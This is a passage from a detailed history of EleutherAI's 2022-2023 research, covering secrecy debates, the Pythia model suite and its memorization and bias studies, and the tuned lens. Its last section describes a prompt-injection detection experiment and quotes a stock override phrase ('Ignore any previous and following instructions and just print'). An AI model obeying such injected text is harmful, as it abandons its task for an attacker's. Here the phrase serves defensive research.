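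Conjecture, Leahy and Black's new company, had stricter rules. *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022), published on 29 July, divided its projects into secret, private and public. Each secret project had a written list of the people who knew about it. Any new project that might conceivably make AI more capable would normally start as secret, and the company would dismiss anyone, founders included, who leaked on purpose. The public channels of EleutherAI's server counted as fully public, and staff were to assume they could never take back anything they posted there.

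The case for short lists was partly arithmetic. If each of $n$ people independently keeps a secret with probability $p$, the chance that all of them keep it is $p^n$. For 30 people,

$$0.99^{30}\approx 0.74,\qquad 0.95^{30}\approx 0.21,\qquad 0.90^{30}\approx 0.04.$$

If each person in a 30-person company has a 95% chance of keeping a secret, it will still get out about four times in five, and nothing can be kept secret on a server that anyone can join.

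Conjecture considered it hazardous even for outsiders to learn that the company was interested in a published technique for training networks faster, since this would draw attention to the technique. Projects on EleutherAI's server often started with that kind of remark about a new paper, which Conjecture's policy would have ruled out. Conjecture also acknowledged that secrecy hinders research, because researchers work better when they can put questions to many people. It estimated that 99% of ideas are not solutions and are valuable only for the thinking they prompt in others. Phang's group valued the chat for much the same reason.

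The suspicion that EleutherAI was speeding up AI had cost it at least one grant. Leahy once applied on its behalf to the Long-Term Future Fund, a charitable fund that supported AI safety research. Habryka (2023), who took part in the decision, recalled in *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy* that the fund declined because EleutherAI mostly seemed to do capabilities research, meaning research that makes AI more powerful, but that it was interested in paying some of the same people to work on alignment. This is one side's account, from an email complaining about Leahy's conduct, and it gives no date for the application. If it is accurate, the fund objected to the subject of the work, not to the open channels. Paying people to work on alignment would have supported a few individuals, perhaps without doing much for the server where they had met.

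Nora Belrose, an interpretability researcher who got involved as the server was recovering, defended openness in EleutherAI's second retrospective. She thought too many people concerned with alignment saw open models and open publication as bad for the world, either because they would hasten very powerful AI or because they might help the wrong people. She understood the worry but strongly disagreed. She thought EleutherAI mattered because it was by far the most transparent organization working on interpretability and alignment. She did not explain why the worry about acceleration was mistaken, but her own experience is some evidence for the benefits of openness. A friend told her about research in one of the public channels, and she went on to do work with EleutherAI's computers and volunteers that she said she could not have done otherwise.

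Neither side measured how much research on an open server speeds up AI. Conjecture showed with arithmetic that large groups leak, but not how often conversations on EleutherAI's server contained anything worth keeping secret. The risk of sharing research depends largely on its subject. Any company that trains networks can use a faster training method, but an explanation of how an older model stores a fact is less obviously useful to it. The fund's objection had less force by the end of 2022, when EleutherAI was turning from building large models to studying them.

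### Bringing the research back

By EleutherAI's account, even members who never joined a project had come to the server largely to be around those who did. Biderman therefore thought the first task in reviving the server was to get people to organize projects there again, where everyone could see them.

She opened a channel called #interpretability-over-time for her project Pythia, a set of models for studying what happens during training. She also persuaded two other researchers to run projects in public. In #improved-t5, Aran Komatsuzaki investigated whether recent advances in GPT-style models would carry over to models with separate parts for reading and writing text. Katherine Crowson, the text-to-image researcher, took charge of #k-diffusion.

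These channels probably made it easier for newcomers to contribute. An experienced person had already chosen the question and could say which tasks needed doing, so a beginner could read along for a while and then offer to take on something small. Members could still start their own projects, but the recovery began with Biderman asking particular people to lead, so it was not entirely a grassroots effort.

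Biderman blamed the departures largely on unpaid work, so she helped current and former core contributors find funding to treat EleutherAI as a part-time job. Stability AI, which had hired away most of the image researchers, now gave what EleutherAI called critical support. The retrospective does not give the sum or the number of people who received pay. This help was for people who had already proved themselves, so a newcomer would still have had to work unpaid first. Biderman intended to eventually turn EleutherAI into a non-profit research institute.

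The group also had less reason to keep training larger models. By the end of 2022, GPT-NeoX-20B had fallen from first place among freely available language models to a three-way tie for sixth, and the largest was as big as GPT-3. EleutherAI concluded that researchers no longer depended on it for models and that its members could now study the questions they had originally wanted the models for. Some members chose topics other than interpretability. The Polyglot team trained Korean language models, and the Alignment-Minetest team set out to modify an open-source game engine to test for wireheading, in which an AI agent tampers with the source of its reward instead of doing its task.

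EleutherAI also began to publicize its work better, with a new Twitter account and an announcements channel, and activity slowly picked up. The projects, the funding and the publicity all came within a few months, so it is hard to tell which contributed most to the increase. Interpretability grew particularly fast. By the time EleutherAI wrote its second retrospective, nearly a dozen people were working on interpretability papers, and the original channel had become so crowded that the group gave the subject its own section of the server.

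## 2022 to 2023: the Pythia models and the channel on interpretability over training

A finished language model does not show when or why one of its behaviors arose. For example, a model that tends to complete sentences about nurses with "she" may have learned this early or late, gradually or within a few hundred steps, from a handful of documents or from millions. Its final weights could fit any of these histories. EleutherAI noted on its *Interpreting Across Time* project page that most interpretability research treats trained models as static objects. To study how a model changes during training, researchers need its checkpoints and a record of the data it had been trained on by each one.

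EleutherAI had already offered to share the checkpoints of GPT-NeoX-20B but received no serious requests, probably because the files were huge, researchers had to write to someone to get them, and no smaller model with the same training existed for comparison. Biderman's Pythia project removed all three obstacles. EleutherAI put the first Pythia models online on 16 December 2022, and within a week two papers had cited them and a dozen people had written to say they were excited.

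### Sixteen models with the same training

In *Pythia* (2023), Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues described models in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. They trained each size twice, once on the Pile and once on a copy with near-duplicate documents removed. All models trained on the same version processed the same text in the same order, so if the smallest and largest of them behave differently at the same point in training, the difference can't come from the data.

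No other public family of models offered this. The volunteers had trained EleutherAI's earlier models with different code and on slightly different data, although people often treated those models as a family. BLOOM had as few as eight public checkpoints for some sizes, and Facebook's OPT models had two.

Biderman and colleagues put consistency across model sizes ahead of performance. They ran the attention and feed-forward steps in parallel at every size, as in GPT-NeoX-20B, although earlier work had found that this hurt models with fewer than 6 billion parameters. They also gave the small models far more text per training step than usual. To their surprise, the Pythia models did about as well as OPT models of the same size.

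In each step a model read 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or 2,097,152 tokens. Training lasted 143,000 steps:

$$143{,}000 \times 2{,}097{,}152 = 299{,}892{,}736{,}000 \text{ tokens}.$$

The full Pile contains about 334 billion tokens, so the standard models were never trained on roughly a tenth of it. The deduplicated Pile contains 207 billion, so the other eight models started a second pass at around step 98,700. Researchers can look for the effects of repeated data by comparing checkpoints from just before and just after that point. Biderman and colleagues found no evidence that the repetition hurt benchmark scores.

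The Pythia team saved each model before training began (step 0), after steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 512, and then after every thousandth step up to 143,000. That makes 1 + 10 + 143 = 154 checkpoints per model.

### From a checkpoint to the text it had read

After $s$ steps, a Pythia model has trained on $1{,}024\,s$ sequences, or $2{,}097{,}152\,s$ tokens. The step 65,000 checkpoint therefore comes after 66,560,000 sequences, or about 136 billion tokens, 45% of the way through training.

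The calculation also works in reverse. Sequence number $n$ appears in training step $\lceil n/1{,}024 \rceil$, so the five-millionth sequence appears in step 4,883. Someone who wants to know whether the model learned a fact from that sequence can test the checkpoints for steps 4,000 and 5,000. But the model trained on 1,024,000 sequences between those checkpoints, and any of them might have caused a change.

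To see the actual text, a researcher needs the shuffled data, which EleutherAI published with a small program that extracts the sequences for any range of steps. According to the project's instructions, as reproduced by the software index Ecosyste.ms, joining the downloaded pieces takes more than a day but needs no more than 5 GB of memory. The files take up hundreds of gigabytes, but a researcher with a large enough hard drive can do this without a cluster.

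The checkpoint labels in the first release could mislead anyone making these calculations. Three model sizes had used batches of about four million tokens and so had taken half as many steps as the others, and EleutherAI had relabeled their checkpoints to match. For these models, a checkpoint labeled step 1,000 came from step 500. The two largest models had also used a different learning-rate schedule. EleutherAI retrained the whole suite to fix both problems and replaced the public versions on 31 March 2023. The old models are still available with "v0" in their names, and anyone comparing early papers on Pythia has to check which version each one used.

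### Why the sizes changed

The December release ran from 19 million to 13 billion parameters, while the paper gives a range of 70 million to 12 billion because EleutherAI renamed the models on 20 January 2023.

| Name in the paper | Original name | Layers | Numbers per hidden state | GPU-hours for one training run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 19M | 6 | 512 | 510 |
| 160M | 125M | 12 | 768 | 1,030 |
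| 410M | 350M | 24 | 1,024 | 2,540 |
| 1.0B | 800M | 16 | 2,048 | 4,830 |
| 1.4B | 1.3B | 24 | 2,048 | 7,120 |
| 2.8B | 2.7B | 32 | 2,560 | 14,240 |
| 6.9B | 6.7B | 32 | 4,096 | 33,500 |
| 12B | 13B | 36 | 5,120 | 72,300 |

The new names are based on the total number of parameters, including those in the output matrix and in the matrix that turns each input token into a vector. The old name of the smallest model was based on a count without these two matrices. With 50,257 tokens and 512 numbers per vector, each matrix has about 25.7 million parameters. Together they add 51.5 million to the 18.9 million in the rest of the model, for a total of about 70 million.

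In the largest model, the two matrices add only about half a billion parameters, bringing the total to 11.8 billion, so "13B" was too high with or without them. Most of the old names matched those of comparable models in other families, and this one probably came about in a similar way.

### Changing pronouns late in training

In the first of three case studies, Biderman and colleagues took models of four sizes, from 70M to 6.9B parameters, that had been trained on deduplicated data. They repeated the last 7% of training, about 10,000 steps, on the same text but with masculine pronouns changed to feminine ones. For the 1.4B model, they also did this with the last 21%. Changing only the pronouns let them isolate their effect, which would have been mixed with that of many other differences if they had compared two separately collected datasets.

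They tested the retrained models for gender bias with two benchmarks. In WinoBias, a model might get a sentence in which a mover asks a librarian where the books are, and then pick "him" or "her" to replace "the librarian". A score of 1 means the model always picks the stereotyped pronoun, and 0.5 means it does so half the time. Retraining lowered the score at every model size, and the 6.9B model went from favoring the stereotyped pronoun to favoring the other one. CrowS-Pairs compares the probability a model assigns to a stereotyped sentence with the probability it assigns to a less stereotyped version. Bias on this test also fell at every size. The retrained models predicted the last word of a passage nearly as well as before.

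This is good evidence that the pronouns a model sees near the end of training affect these scores, but weaker evidence that the models became fairer. The team had to adapt both tests, which were not designed for this kind of model. The CrowS-Pairs scores also fluctuated during training, and the team could not tell whether the models' bias or the test caused this. A model that had only learned to prefer "her" would also move toward 0.5 on WinoBias if the test had about as many stereotypically female jobs as male ones.

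### Whether the order of the data affects memorization

Language models can reproduce some of their training text word for word, which is a problem if that text includes somebody's phone number. Several of the researchers expected a model to memorize more of the text that came late in training, because there would be less time to absorb it into the model's general knowledge. If so, developers could protect private text by moving it to the beginning of training.

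To test this, they gave the finished 12B model the first 32 tokens of each training sequence and checked whether it produced the next 32 exactly. They then counted the memorized sequences in each successive group of 512. If these turn up independently at a constant average rate $\lambda$ per group, the count $N$ follows a Poisson distribution:

$$P(N=n)=\frac{\lambda^n e^{-\lambda}}{n!}.$$

The counts fitted this distribution very closely, with and without deduplication. If the rate had instead drifted during training, the counts would have been more spread out, because

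$$\mathrm{Var}(N)=\mathrm{E}[\lambda]+\mathrm{Var}(\lambda),$$

and the last term is zero only for a constant rate. The check would therefore have revealed a strong trend, though perhaps not a slight one. Biderman and colleagues concluded that developers can't prevent memorization by reordering the data. They still suggested putting sensitive text first, so that a test partway through training might give an early warning.

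The study covered only 64 tokens of each 2,048-token sequence, or about 3% of the text, and did not count near-exact copies. Checking all reasonable lengths of prompt and continuation would have taken about as much compute as training all the models again.

### Common numbers and correct answers

In the third case study, the researchers tested when a model starts doing better on questions about things that appear often in its training data. They had the deduplicated models multiply a number from 0 to 99 by a number from 1 to 50, and counted how often the first number had appeared in the text each checkpoint was trained on. The table shows the accuracy gap, apparently in percentage points, between the most and least common tenths of the first numbers when the prompt included four worked examples.

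| Training step | 160M | 1.0B | 2.8B | 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13,000 | 2.8 | 7.8 | 12.6 | 13.2 |
| 39,000 | 7.0 | 11.8 | 33.6 | 29.0 |
| 65,000 | 4.0 | 12.8 | 34.4 | 47.0 |
| 91,000 | 11.2 | 11.0 | 46.4 | 58.0 |
| 117,000 | 4.0 | 11.0 | 66.6 | 72.4 |
| 143,000 | 8.6 | 12.8 | 66.0 | 75.6 |

In the larger models, performance on trivia questions also became more closely related to frequency, which the researchers measured by counting the training sequences that mentioned all the main people, places or things in a question and its answer. They described a "phase change" after step 65,000 in models with at least 2.8 billion parameters. The multiplication results look more gradual, since both larger models already had a gap of about 30 points at step 39,000.

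Frequency may not be the whole cause, either, because the most common numbers presumably include 1, 2 and 10, which are also easy to multiply by. The small models rarely got any answers right, so they had little room to show a gap. The 2.8B model finished with a gap of only 4 points when the prompt had no worked examples.

### Who did the work

The channel Biderman had opened for the project, #interpretability-over-time, was presumably the one EleutherAI called #interpreting-across-time in May 2023. EleutherAI now lists "Interpretability Over Time" as one of its continuing lines of research.

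The paper has 13 authors. Biderman conceived and led the project and designed the memorization and frequency experiments. Hailey Schoelkopf trained the models, prepared every checkpoint for download and planned the gender study. Quentin Anthony and Shivanshu Purohit made the training code faster. USVSN Sai Prashanth ran the memorization study, Lintang Sutawika ran the frequency study, and Herbie Bradley ran the WinoBias tests. Kyle O'Brien and Eric Hallahan ran standard benchmarks. Hallahan, who had started on the server as a silent reader, also made most of the plots. Aviya Skowron wrote the documentation.

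The other three listed no EleutherAI affiliation. Mohammad Aflah Khan, at a technical institute in Delhi, and Oskar van der Wal, at the University of Amsterdam, helped with CrowS-Pairs. Edward Raff, at the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton, advised.

It is harder to say who was a volunteer. Biderman also worked at Booz Allen Hamilton, Schoelkopf was at Yale, Bradley at Cambridge, Sutawika at the company Datasaur.ai and Purohit at Stability AI. Public research grants in the Netherlands and Britain supported van der Wal and Bradley. Five authors listed EleutherAI as their only affiliation, but the paper does not say whether EleutherAI paid them. In early 2023 EleutherAI announced that it was forming a non-profit institute and that more than twenty regular contributors were now doing research full time. Biderman became executive director and head of research, according to The Decoder's *EleutherAI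 went from Discord coders to a truly open AI research organization*. Some authors may therefore have started Pythia unpaid and finished it on a salary. Schoelkopf, whom Biderman had met through BigScience, said he got involved by being in the right place at the right time.

Training the 12B model took about twelve days on 256 A100 GPUs and would have taken more than eight years on one. Training two versions of each model, then repeating the full process once, took a total of 544,280 GPU-hours, which Stability AI provided. Before the second round, an outside contributor, Vincent Hellendoorn, had updated the code with a faster method of computing attention, which saved a good deal of time.

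The pronoun experiment also needed a cluster, because 7% of the 6.9B model's training run is about 2,300 GPU-hours. The memorization test used only one thirty-second of each sequence, and running a model over text takes about a third as much compute as training on it. The test therefore took at least 1% of the training compute, or about 750 GPU-hours for the 12B model.

Writing documentation, making plots and analyzing finished results didn't require such hardware. According to Pythia Paths, an independent website about the models, a laptop can run a few checkpoints of the smallest ones. Newcomers could do this work before anyone trusted them with hundreds of GPUs, and it led to larger projects for O'Brien, Khan and van der Wal.

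### Checking a draft on the server

Seven of the Pythia authors also asked whether a developer could predict, before paying to train a large model, which sequences it would memorize. *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models* (Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues, 2023) made these predictions from smaller models and early checkpoints.

Of the sequences that the 70M model memorized, the 12B model also memorized 95.6%, but these made up only 19.7% of everything the 12B model memorized. The 70M model therefore predicted the 12B model's memorization with high precision but low recall. A developer worried about private data needs high recall, because the finished model may memorize a sequence that the prediction missed. Even the 6.9B model, which takes almost half as much compute to train as the 12B, missed about a fifth of the sequences the 12B model memorized.

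Early checkpoints were little better. About 16% of the way through training, of the sequences it had already seen and would eventually memorize, the 12B model could reproduce only half. It could reproduce the rest only later, after training on other text. This may help explain why a sequence's position in the training order made so little difference to whether the model memorized it. It also means that a model that can't reproduce a sequence early in training may still reproduce it later.

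Biderman and colleagues shared early drafts with the interpretability reading group and the whole Discord server. They thanked Nicholas Turner, Amaru Cuba Gyllenste and someone called Gurkenglas for finding errors and questioning assumptions. They also disclosed that a bug in their analysis code had substantially inflated the recall reported for early checkpoints in a previous draft, and they changed their conclusions accordingly. They did not say who found the bug. Still, a person could contribute usefully to the community's research by reading drafts carefully, without hardware or authorship.

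### A later project on why models memorize

A list of every sequence that Pythia had memorized was now public, so other people could study it without repeating the heavy computation behind it. *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (Prashanth, Deng and colleagues, 2024) divided the list into three categories. A model recites text that appears many times in its training data, such as a software license. It reconstructs text that follows an obvious pattern, such as a run of increasing numbers, and could do so without having seen that exact text. All other memorized sequences count as recollection.

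They needed to decide how many duplicates counted as "many times". How predictable a sequence was to the model was a good guide to whether the model had memorized it for rare sequences, but not for common ones. The difference in predictability between memorized and other text was greatest at six duplicates, so they made six the minimum for recitation.

Recitation accounted for most of the memorized text at every model size, but recollection grew fastest, from 4.49% of memorized text in the 70M model to 11.34% in the 12B. Recollection's share also rose during most of the 12B model's training, which suggests that the model was not just memorizing the same common passages through repetition. About 86% of the way through training, reconstruction suddenly increased. Prashanth and colleagues guessed that the model had learned to handle more complex patterns, but left this for others to investigate.

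The researchers tested their categories by using them to predict which sequences a model would memorize. Three simple statistical models, one per category, generally did better than a single model for all sequences or three models based on an automatically chosen division. But their predictions had low precision for recollection, the most important category for privacy. Recollection is also partly a catch-all for sequences that fit neither of the other two categories. Much of the recollected text was legal or religious, and the researchers suspected that it consisted of slight variations on common passages.

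Most of the 12 authors had a university or employer besides EleutherAI, so their work with EleutherAI was probably largely voluntary. Jyothir S V, who was also at New York University, had the initial idea and ran early experiments. Alvin Deng built the data pipeline. O'Brien, who had run benchmarks for Pythia and now also worked at Microsoft, reviewed the literature and helped manage the project. Khan, who by then listed EleutherAI as an affiliation, helped write the code that detected patterns. Jacob Ray Fuehne labeled data, which takes patience more than experience. Researchers at Harvard and Google DeepMind supervised, and EleutherAI and CoreWeave supplied the computing power.

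This resembles the route Phang and colleagues described in 2022, from one person's early experiments to a team with shared hardware. But here the team had supervisors from two of the best-known institutions in the field, which most newcomers could not expect.

### Training the models again with different random seeds

All of these studies relied on one training run for each model size and version of the data. A different random seed, the number that determines a model's starting weights and the order of its data, might have given different results. Biderman and colleagues had considered using more seeds in 2023, but estimated that 25 would cost about $10 million in computing.

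During a research internship at EleutherAI, van der Wal started a version that needed less compute. For *PolyPythias* (2025), van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues trained nine more models at each of five sizes from 14M to 410M, again with Stability AI's hardware. With the existing models, that made ten runs per size. At Pythia's training speeds, the 27 new runs at 70M and above would have taken about 37,000 GPU-hours, roughly half as many as training one 12B model.

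Average accuracy hardly depended on the seed. At every size, models began to give non-random answers around step 1,000, or about 2 billion tokens. Anthropic's researchers had seen induction heads form close to this point in their own models.

Individual answers varied much more. The researchers measured agreement between runs with Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the share of questions on which two models give the same answer and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. Kappa settled at about 0.5. For questions with four equally likely options, this means that two models agree about 62% of the time. Two runs can therefore have the same score while getting different questions right, so an explanation of why one model gives a particular answer may not apply to its siblings.

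Two of the ten 410M runs, with seeds 3 and 4, had jumps in training error and finished with unusually low accuracy. If EleutherAI had published only one of these runs in 2023, researchers comparing model sizes might have tried to explain a dip at 410M that was just bad luck. Statistics of the weights showed that both runs differed from the others well before their accuracy fell. But the researchers could only predict final performance reliably after 120,000 of the 143,000 steps, too late to save much money by stopping a bad run.

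The new runs weakened part of the pronoun study. Scores on several gender-bias tests, including a version of CrowS-Pairs, varied widely between seeds, and van der Wal and colleagues attributed this more to unreliable tests than to real differences in bias. The original and retrained models in the pronoun study shared a seed and most of their training, so variation between seeds may overstate the uncertainty in comparing them. Even so, a small change on CrowS-Pairs in a single run now looks less convincing. Van der Wal and colleagues did not retest WinoBias.

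They did not repeat the memorization or frequency experiments either. The frequency effect appeared only in models of 2.8B parameters and above, and the late increase in reconstruction appeared in the 12B model. Both are well above their largest size, so nobody can tell from these runs whether the timing of either effect depends on the seed.

Each new seed changed both the starting weights and the data, so a difference between two runs could come from either. EleutherAI has also released several 160M models in which only one of the two changes.

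A file-naming mistake complicates some of the comparisons. Until 27 February 2026, the download page for EleutherAI's *Pythia-14M* offered a model trained on the deduplicated Pile instead of the standard Pile. Pythia Paths reports the same error for the 31M model and traces both models to the archived PolyPythias results, where they served as seed 0. The other nine seeds used the standard Pile. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement between runs by comparing each run with seed 0, so their results for these two sizes partly reflect the difference in training data. The results for 70M and above are unaffected.

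## 2022 to 2023: the tuned lens, an abandoned idea finished by a newcomer

Researchers could use the Pythia checkpoints to follow a model through its training, and the tuned lens to trace a single prediction through the layers of a trained model. Nora Belrose revived the stalled tuned lens project and published it with seven co-authors in March 2023.

### The logit lens

The tuned lens corrects an older method, the logit lens, which a blogger called nostalgebraist introduced in *interpreting GPT* (2020). A transformer normally applies its output matrix $W$ only to the last hidden state. nostalgebraist also applied it to those of earlier layers in GPT-2:

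$$\mathrm{LogitLens}(h_l) = W\,\mathrm{LayerNorm}(h_l).$$

LayerNorm is a rescaling step that the model also applies before its real output. The output scores are called logits, and anyone with the model's weights can compute them without training anything.

It could easily have produced gibberish. As nostalgebraist pointed out, a model could rotate its hidden state arbitrarily at every layer and still compute the same thing, and applying $W$ to the middle layers would then give meaningless output. But each layer of a transformer only adds to the hidden state, so the coordinates tend to stay the same unless changing them is useful. Training also usually penalizes large weights, which favors many small changes over a few big ones.

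In GPT-2, the earliest layers produced nonsense or crude guesses, such as a word of the right part of speech, and later layers improved on them. Given the abstract of the GPT-3 paper up to "model with 175", the middle layers predicted "million" and the final layer predicted a comma, but the correct next word was "billion". In another test, the correct next word was "plasma", which had appeared earlier in the text. The model predicted it only in the last few layers, although the repetition was obvious from the input.

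nostalgebraist first concluded that GPT-2 discards the input token almost immediately. A reader called Gurkenglas, a name that also appears among the people who checked the memorization draft for EleutherAI, objected that the plots behind this conclusion were misleading. When nostalgebraist measured the change from the input's side instead, the jump after the first layer was far smaller.

### Why it failed on GPT-Neo

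In 2021 nostalgebraist tried the logit lens on other models, including EleutherAI's GPT-Neo, and got little useful information out of GPT-Neo's middle layers. A variant that also ran the hidden state through the model's last layer before reading it helped only partly. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, show that this variant produced nothing interpretable before layer 21 of GPT-Neo-2.7B. The logit lens had a different fault on BLOOM and the smallest OPT model. In more than half the layers, its top prediction was often the token the model had just read, which is hardly ever a sensible next word.

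Even where the readout looked reasonable, it favored some tokens over others. Belrose and colleagues measured this by averaging the probability of each token over a large body of text, once for a middle layer's readout and once for the model's real output. If the middle layer is merely less certain than the output, the two averages should be about the same. In GPT-Neo-2.7B they differed by 4 to 5 bits at most layers. By the same measure, the outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B differ by only 0.0068 bits.

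This makes it hard to treat the sequence of readouts as a model gradually updating its beliefs. Someone who knew that layer 10 always gave "the" too little probability could bet on "the" at the odds implied by layer 10 and make money on average. A rational agent's beliefs should not move in a predictable direction, so at least some of the movement between layers had to come from the lens.

### From the logit lens to the tuned lens

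Write $F_k(h_k)$ for whatever a layer adds to the hidden state $h_k$. In a model with $L$ layers, the real output is then

$$W\,\mathrm{LayerNorm}\Big(h_l + \sum_{k=l}^{L-1} F_k(h_k)\Big).$$

The logit lens replaces the whole sum with zero. That does little harm if the later layers' additions average out to about zero, but a network has no reason to make them do so. It may add nearly the same vector to every hidden state and come to depend on it. Belrose and colleagues therefore replaced the sum with a constant vector $b_l$, which they learned separately for each layer:

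$$\mathrm{LogitLens}(h_l + b_l).$$

A constant can't correct for the other problem, which is that layers represent the same information differently. In Pythia 12B, two of the 5,120 numbers in the hidden state become enormous at layer 4 and dominate everything else. When the researchers removed those two, they still found that the pattern of variation in the hidden states changed steadily with depth, and it often changed sharply at the last layer, which is the only one that $W$ was trained to read. So they also learned a matrix $A_l$ for each layer, which translates its coordinates into those of the last:

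$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_l(h_l) = \mathrm{LogitLens}(A_l h_l + b_l).$$

Multiplying by a matrix and adding a constant is called an affine map, and Belrose and colleagues call the pair $(A_l, b_l)$ a translator. The model itself, including $W$, stays unchanged, which keeps the translators fairly small. Each translator for Pythia 12B has about 26 million numbers, whereas a new output matrix for one layer would have about 257 million. Belrose and colleagues also tried learning new output matrices, but these needed much more training and often ended up worse.

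### What the lens learns to match

The researchers trained each translator to bring its readout $q$ close to the model's own final prediction $p$. The measure of closeness was the KL divergence,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_v p(v)\log_2\frac{p(v)}{q(v)},$$

where the sum runs over the vocabulary. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as $q$ gives less probability to tokens that the model considers likely.

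They trained the translator to match the model's own final prediction, not the token that actually comes next in the text, as in ordinary training, because that would have rewarded the translator for predicting better than the model. Suppose a middle layer contains a clue that the next word is "billion", but the later layers don't use the clue and the model predicts "million". A translator trained on the true text would learn to use the clue and would output "billion", so a reader would wrongly think that the model had been about to output "billion" too.

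A made-up example without LayerNorm shows what the two corrections do. The hidden state has two numbers, and the vocabulary has three tokens. The score for "cat" is the first number, the score for "dog" is the second, and the score for "the" is minus their sum. For one input text, the middle layer's hidden state is $(-2, 0)$, and the model's final prediction is 90% "cat", 8% "dog" and 2% "the".

| Readout | Vector that $W$ reads | "cat" | "dog" | "the" | KL divergence from the final prediction |
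|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | $(-2, 0)$ | 1.6% | 11.7% | 86.7% | 5.1 bits |
| With a constant $(2, 2)$ | $(0, 2)$ | 11.7% | 86.7% | 1.6% | 2.4 bits |
| With the constant and a matrix that swaps the two numbers | $(2, 0)$ | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% | 0.01 bits |

A different constant would have been enough for this text alone, but the same translator has to work for every text. Suppose that after another text the hidden state is $(0, -2)$ and the model goes on to predict "dog". The logit lens gives "the" again. To rank "cat" above "dog" for the first text, the constant's first number has to exceed its second by more than 2, but to rank "dog" above "cat" for the new text, its second has to exceed its first by more than 2. No constant can do both, while the swap gets both texts right.

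### Training and results

The translators started as the identity, which changes nothing, so training began from the logit lens. It lasted 250 steps of $2^{18}$ tokens each, or about 66 million tokens in total, roughly 0.02% of the tokens used to train a Pythia model. Training a full set of translators took less than an hour on a machine with eight A40 GPUs. Most hobbyists don't have that hardware at home, but the total was under 8 GPU-hours, a tiny fraction of what one training run of Pythia 12B took. The team also published trained lenses for common models, so a newcomer could use the readouts without training anything.

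Belrose and colleagues tested the lens on 16.4 million tokens per model and measured perplexity, which is how uncertain a model is about the text. A perplexity of 10 is like choosing among ten equally likely tokens. For GPT-NeoX-20B and every size of Pythia they tried, the tuned lens had lower perplexity than the logit lens at every layer, and its results varied less from one model to another. It also removed most of the bias in GPT-Neo-2.7B. On the opening of *A Tale of Two Cities*, the readouts from Pythia 12B became very confident in early layers after "It was the best of times", presumably because the model had memorized the passage.

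Both lenses assume that a transformer improves its prediction a little at each layer, and the team found some direct support for this. In Pythia 6.9B, the vector each layer added pointed at least slightly toward lower error 95% of the time or more. The team also deleted the model's 32 layers one at a time. Deleting the first severely damaged its predictions, but deleting any other barely affected perplexity.

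A translator trained for one layer usually worked on nearby layers with only a small loss of accuracy. The loss was larger when the two layers' hidden states varied in less similar ways (the rank correlation between similarity and loss was −0.78), which fits the explanation that layers gradually change coordinates.

Lenses also worked on fine-tuned versions of the models they were trained on. The team took a lens trained on LLaMA 13B, a model from Meta, and used it on Vicuna 13B, a chat model that other researchers had fine-tuned from LLaMA. On ordinary text it was at most 0.3 bits per byte worse than a lens trained on Vicuna itself, and on a set of chat conversations the two lenses did not differ significantly. Vicuna came out about two weeks after the paper, so the team must have added this experiment to a later version.

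The lens worked less well for reading weights. Other researchers had found that multiplying parts of a model's weight matrices by $W$ sometimes produces top tokens that form a recognizable group, such as prepositions or countries. Belrose and colleagues scored such groups by how similar their words were, with and without the tuned lens, on the smallest Pythia model they used for this. The tuned lens gave much higher scores, but it also gave higher scores to random matrices. In their own numbers, the gap between real and random matrices was wider with the tuned lens in only five of eight comparisons, although they wrote that it was consistently wider. Early tests on larger models showed much less benefit.

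### Testing whether the model uses the same information

A lens can predict the model's output accurately by relying on a pattern in the hidden state that correlates with the output but that the later layers never use. To check for this, Belrose and colleagues developed causal basis extraction, which finds the directions in the hidden state that most influence the lens's predictions and then tests whether they also influence the model's.

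A direction is a unit vector $v$, and the amount of $v$ in a hidden state $h$ is the inner product $\langle h, v\rangle$. To erase a direction, the researchers set this amount to its average over many texts. They didn't set it to zero because a network may depend on the amount being, say, always near 50. Zero would then break the network even if the direction carried no information about the text. The influence of $v$ on a function $f$, such as the tuned lens, is the average change in the output when $v$ is erased:

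$$\sigma(v; f)=\mathbb{E}_h\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(f(h)\,\|\,f(h_{\text{without }v})\big)\big].$$

The algorithm searches for the direction that most influences the lens, then for the most influential direction at right angles to that one, and so on. The researchers then erased each direction from the model's hidden state and ran the remaining layers.

At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the directions with more influence on the lens also had more influence on the model, with a rank correlation of 0.89. No direction had a large influence on the lens but little on the model. Such a direction would suggest that the lens relied on a pattern the model didn't use. Even directions that hardly affected the lens had a small effect on the model.

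A direction could still be important to both the lens and the model but affect them differently, for instance by raising the lens's probability for "dog" and the model's probability for "cat". To test this, the team replaced the values of the ten most important directions at each layer of Pythia 160M with values from an unrelated text, then compared how the lens's and the model's probabilities changed. The changes were more similar at later layers, and somewhat more similar with the tuned lens than with the logit lens.

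This is better evidence than a low perplexity because the researchers intervened in the model rather than only observing it. But they ran both tests on small models, and the search is slow because it has to find thousands of directions per layer in a large model, one at a time. The tests also don't show how the model gets from the information in a middle layer to its answer.

### False examples and prompt injection

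Danny Halawi, one of the co-authors, had already used the logit lens to study prompts that contain wrong examples. If a prompt shows several questions with false answers, a model tends to copy the pattern and answer falsely too. Halawi and two colleagues had found that the readouts of earlier layers were often more accurate than the final answer. The logit lens worked too poorly on BLOOM and GPT-Neo to test this, but with the tuned lens the team got similar results for one BLOOM model and two GPT-Neo models. Accuracy peaked at an early layer and fell to chance by the last.

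If misleading prompts disturb how a model's predictions change from layer to layer, those changes might also reveal an attack. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in text that the model processes, to make it ignore its task. Belrose and colleagues ran Pythia 12B on nine multiple-choice benchmarks. In half the conditions, they added a message that began "Ignore any previous and following instructions and just print", followed by a wrong answer. For each prompt, they recorded the log probability of every answer at every layer, about 144 numbers for a four-answer question and a 36-layer model. They then gave these numbers to a standard outlier detector fitted only on normal prompts.

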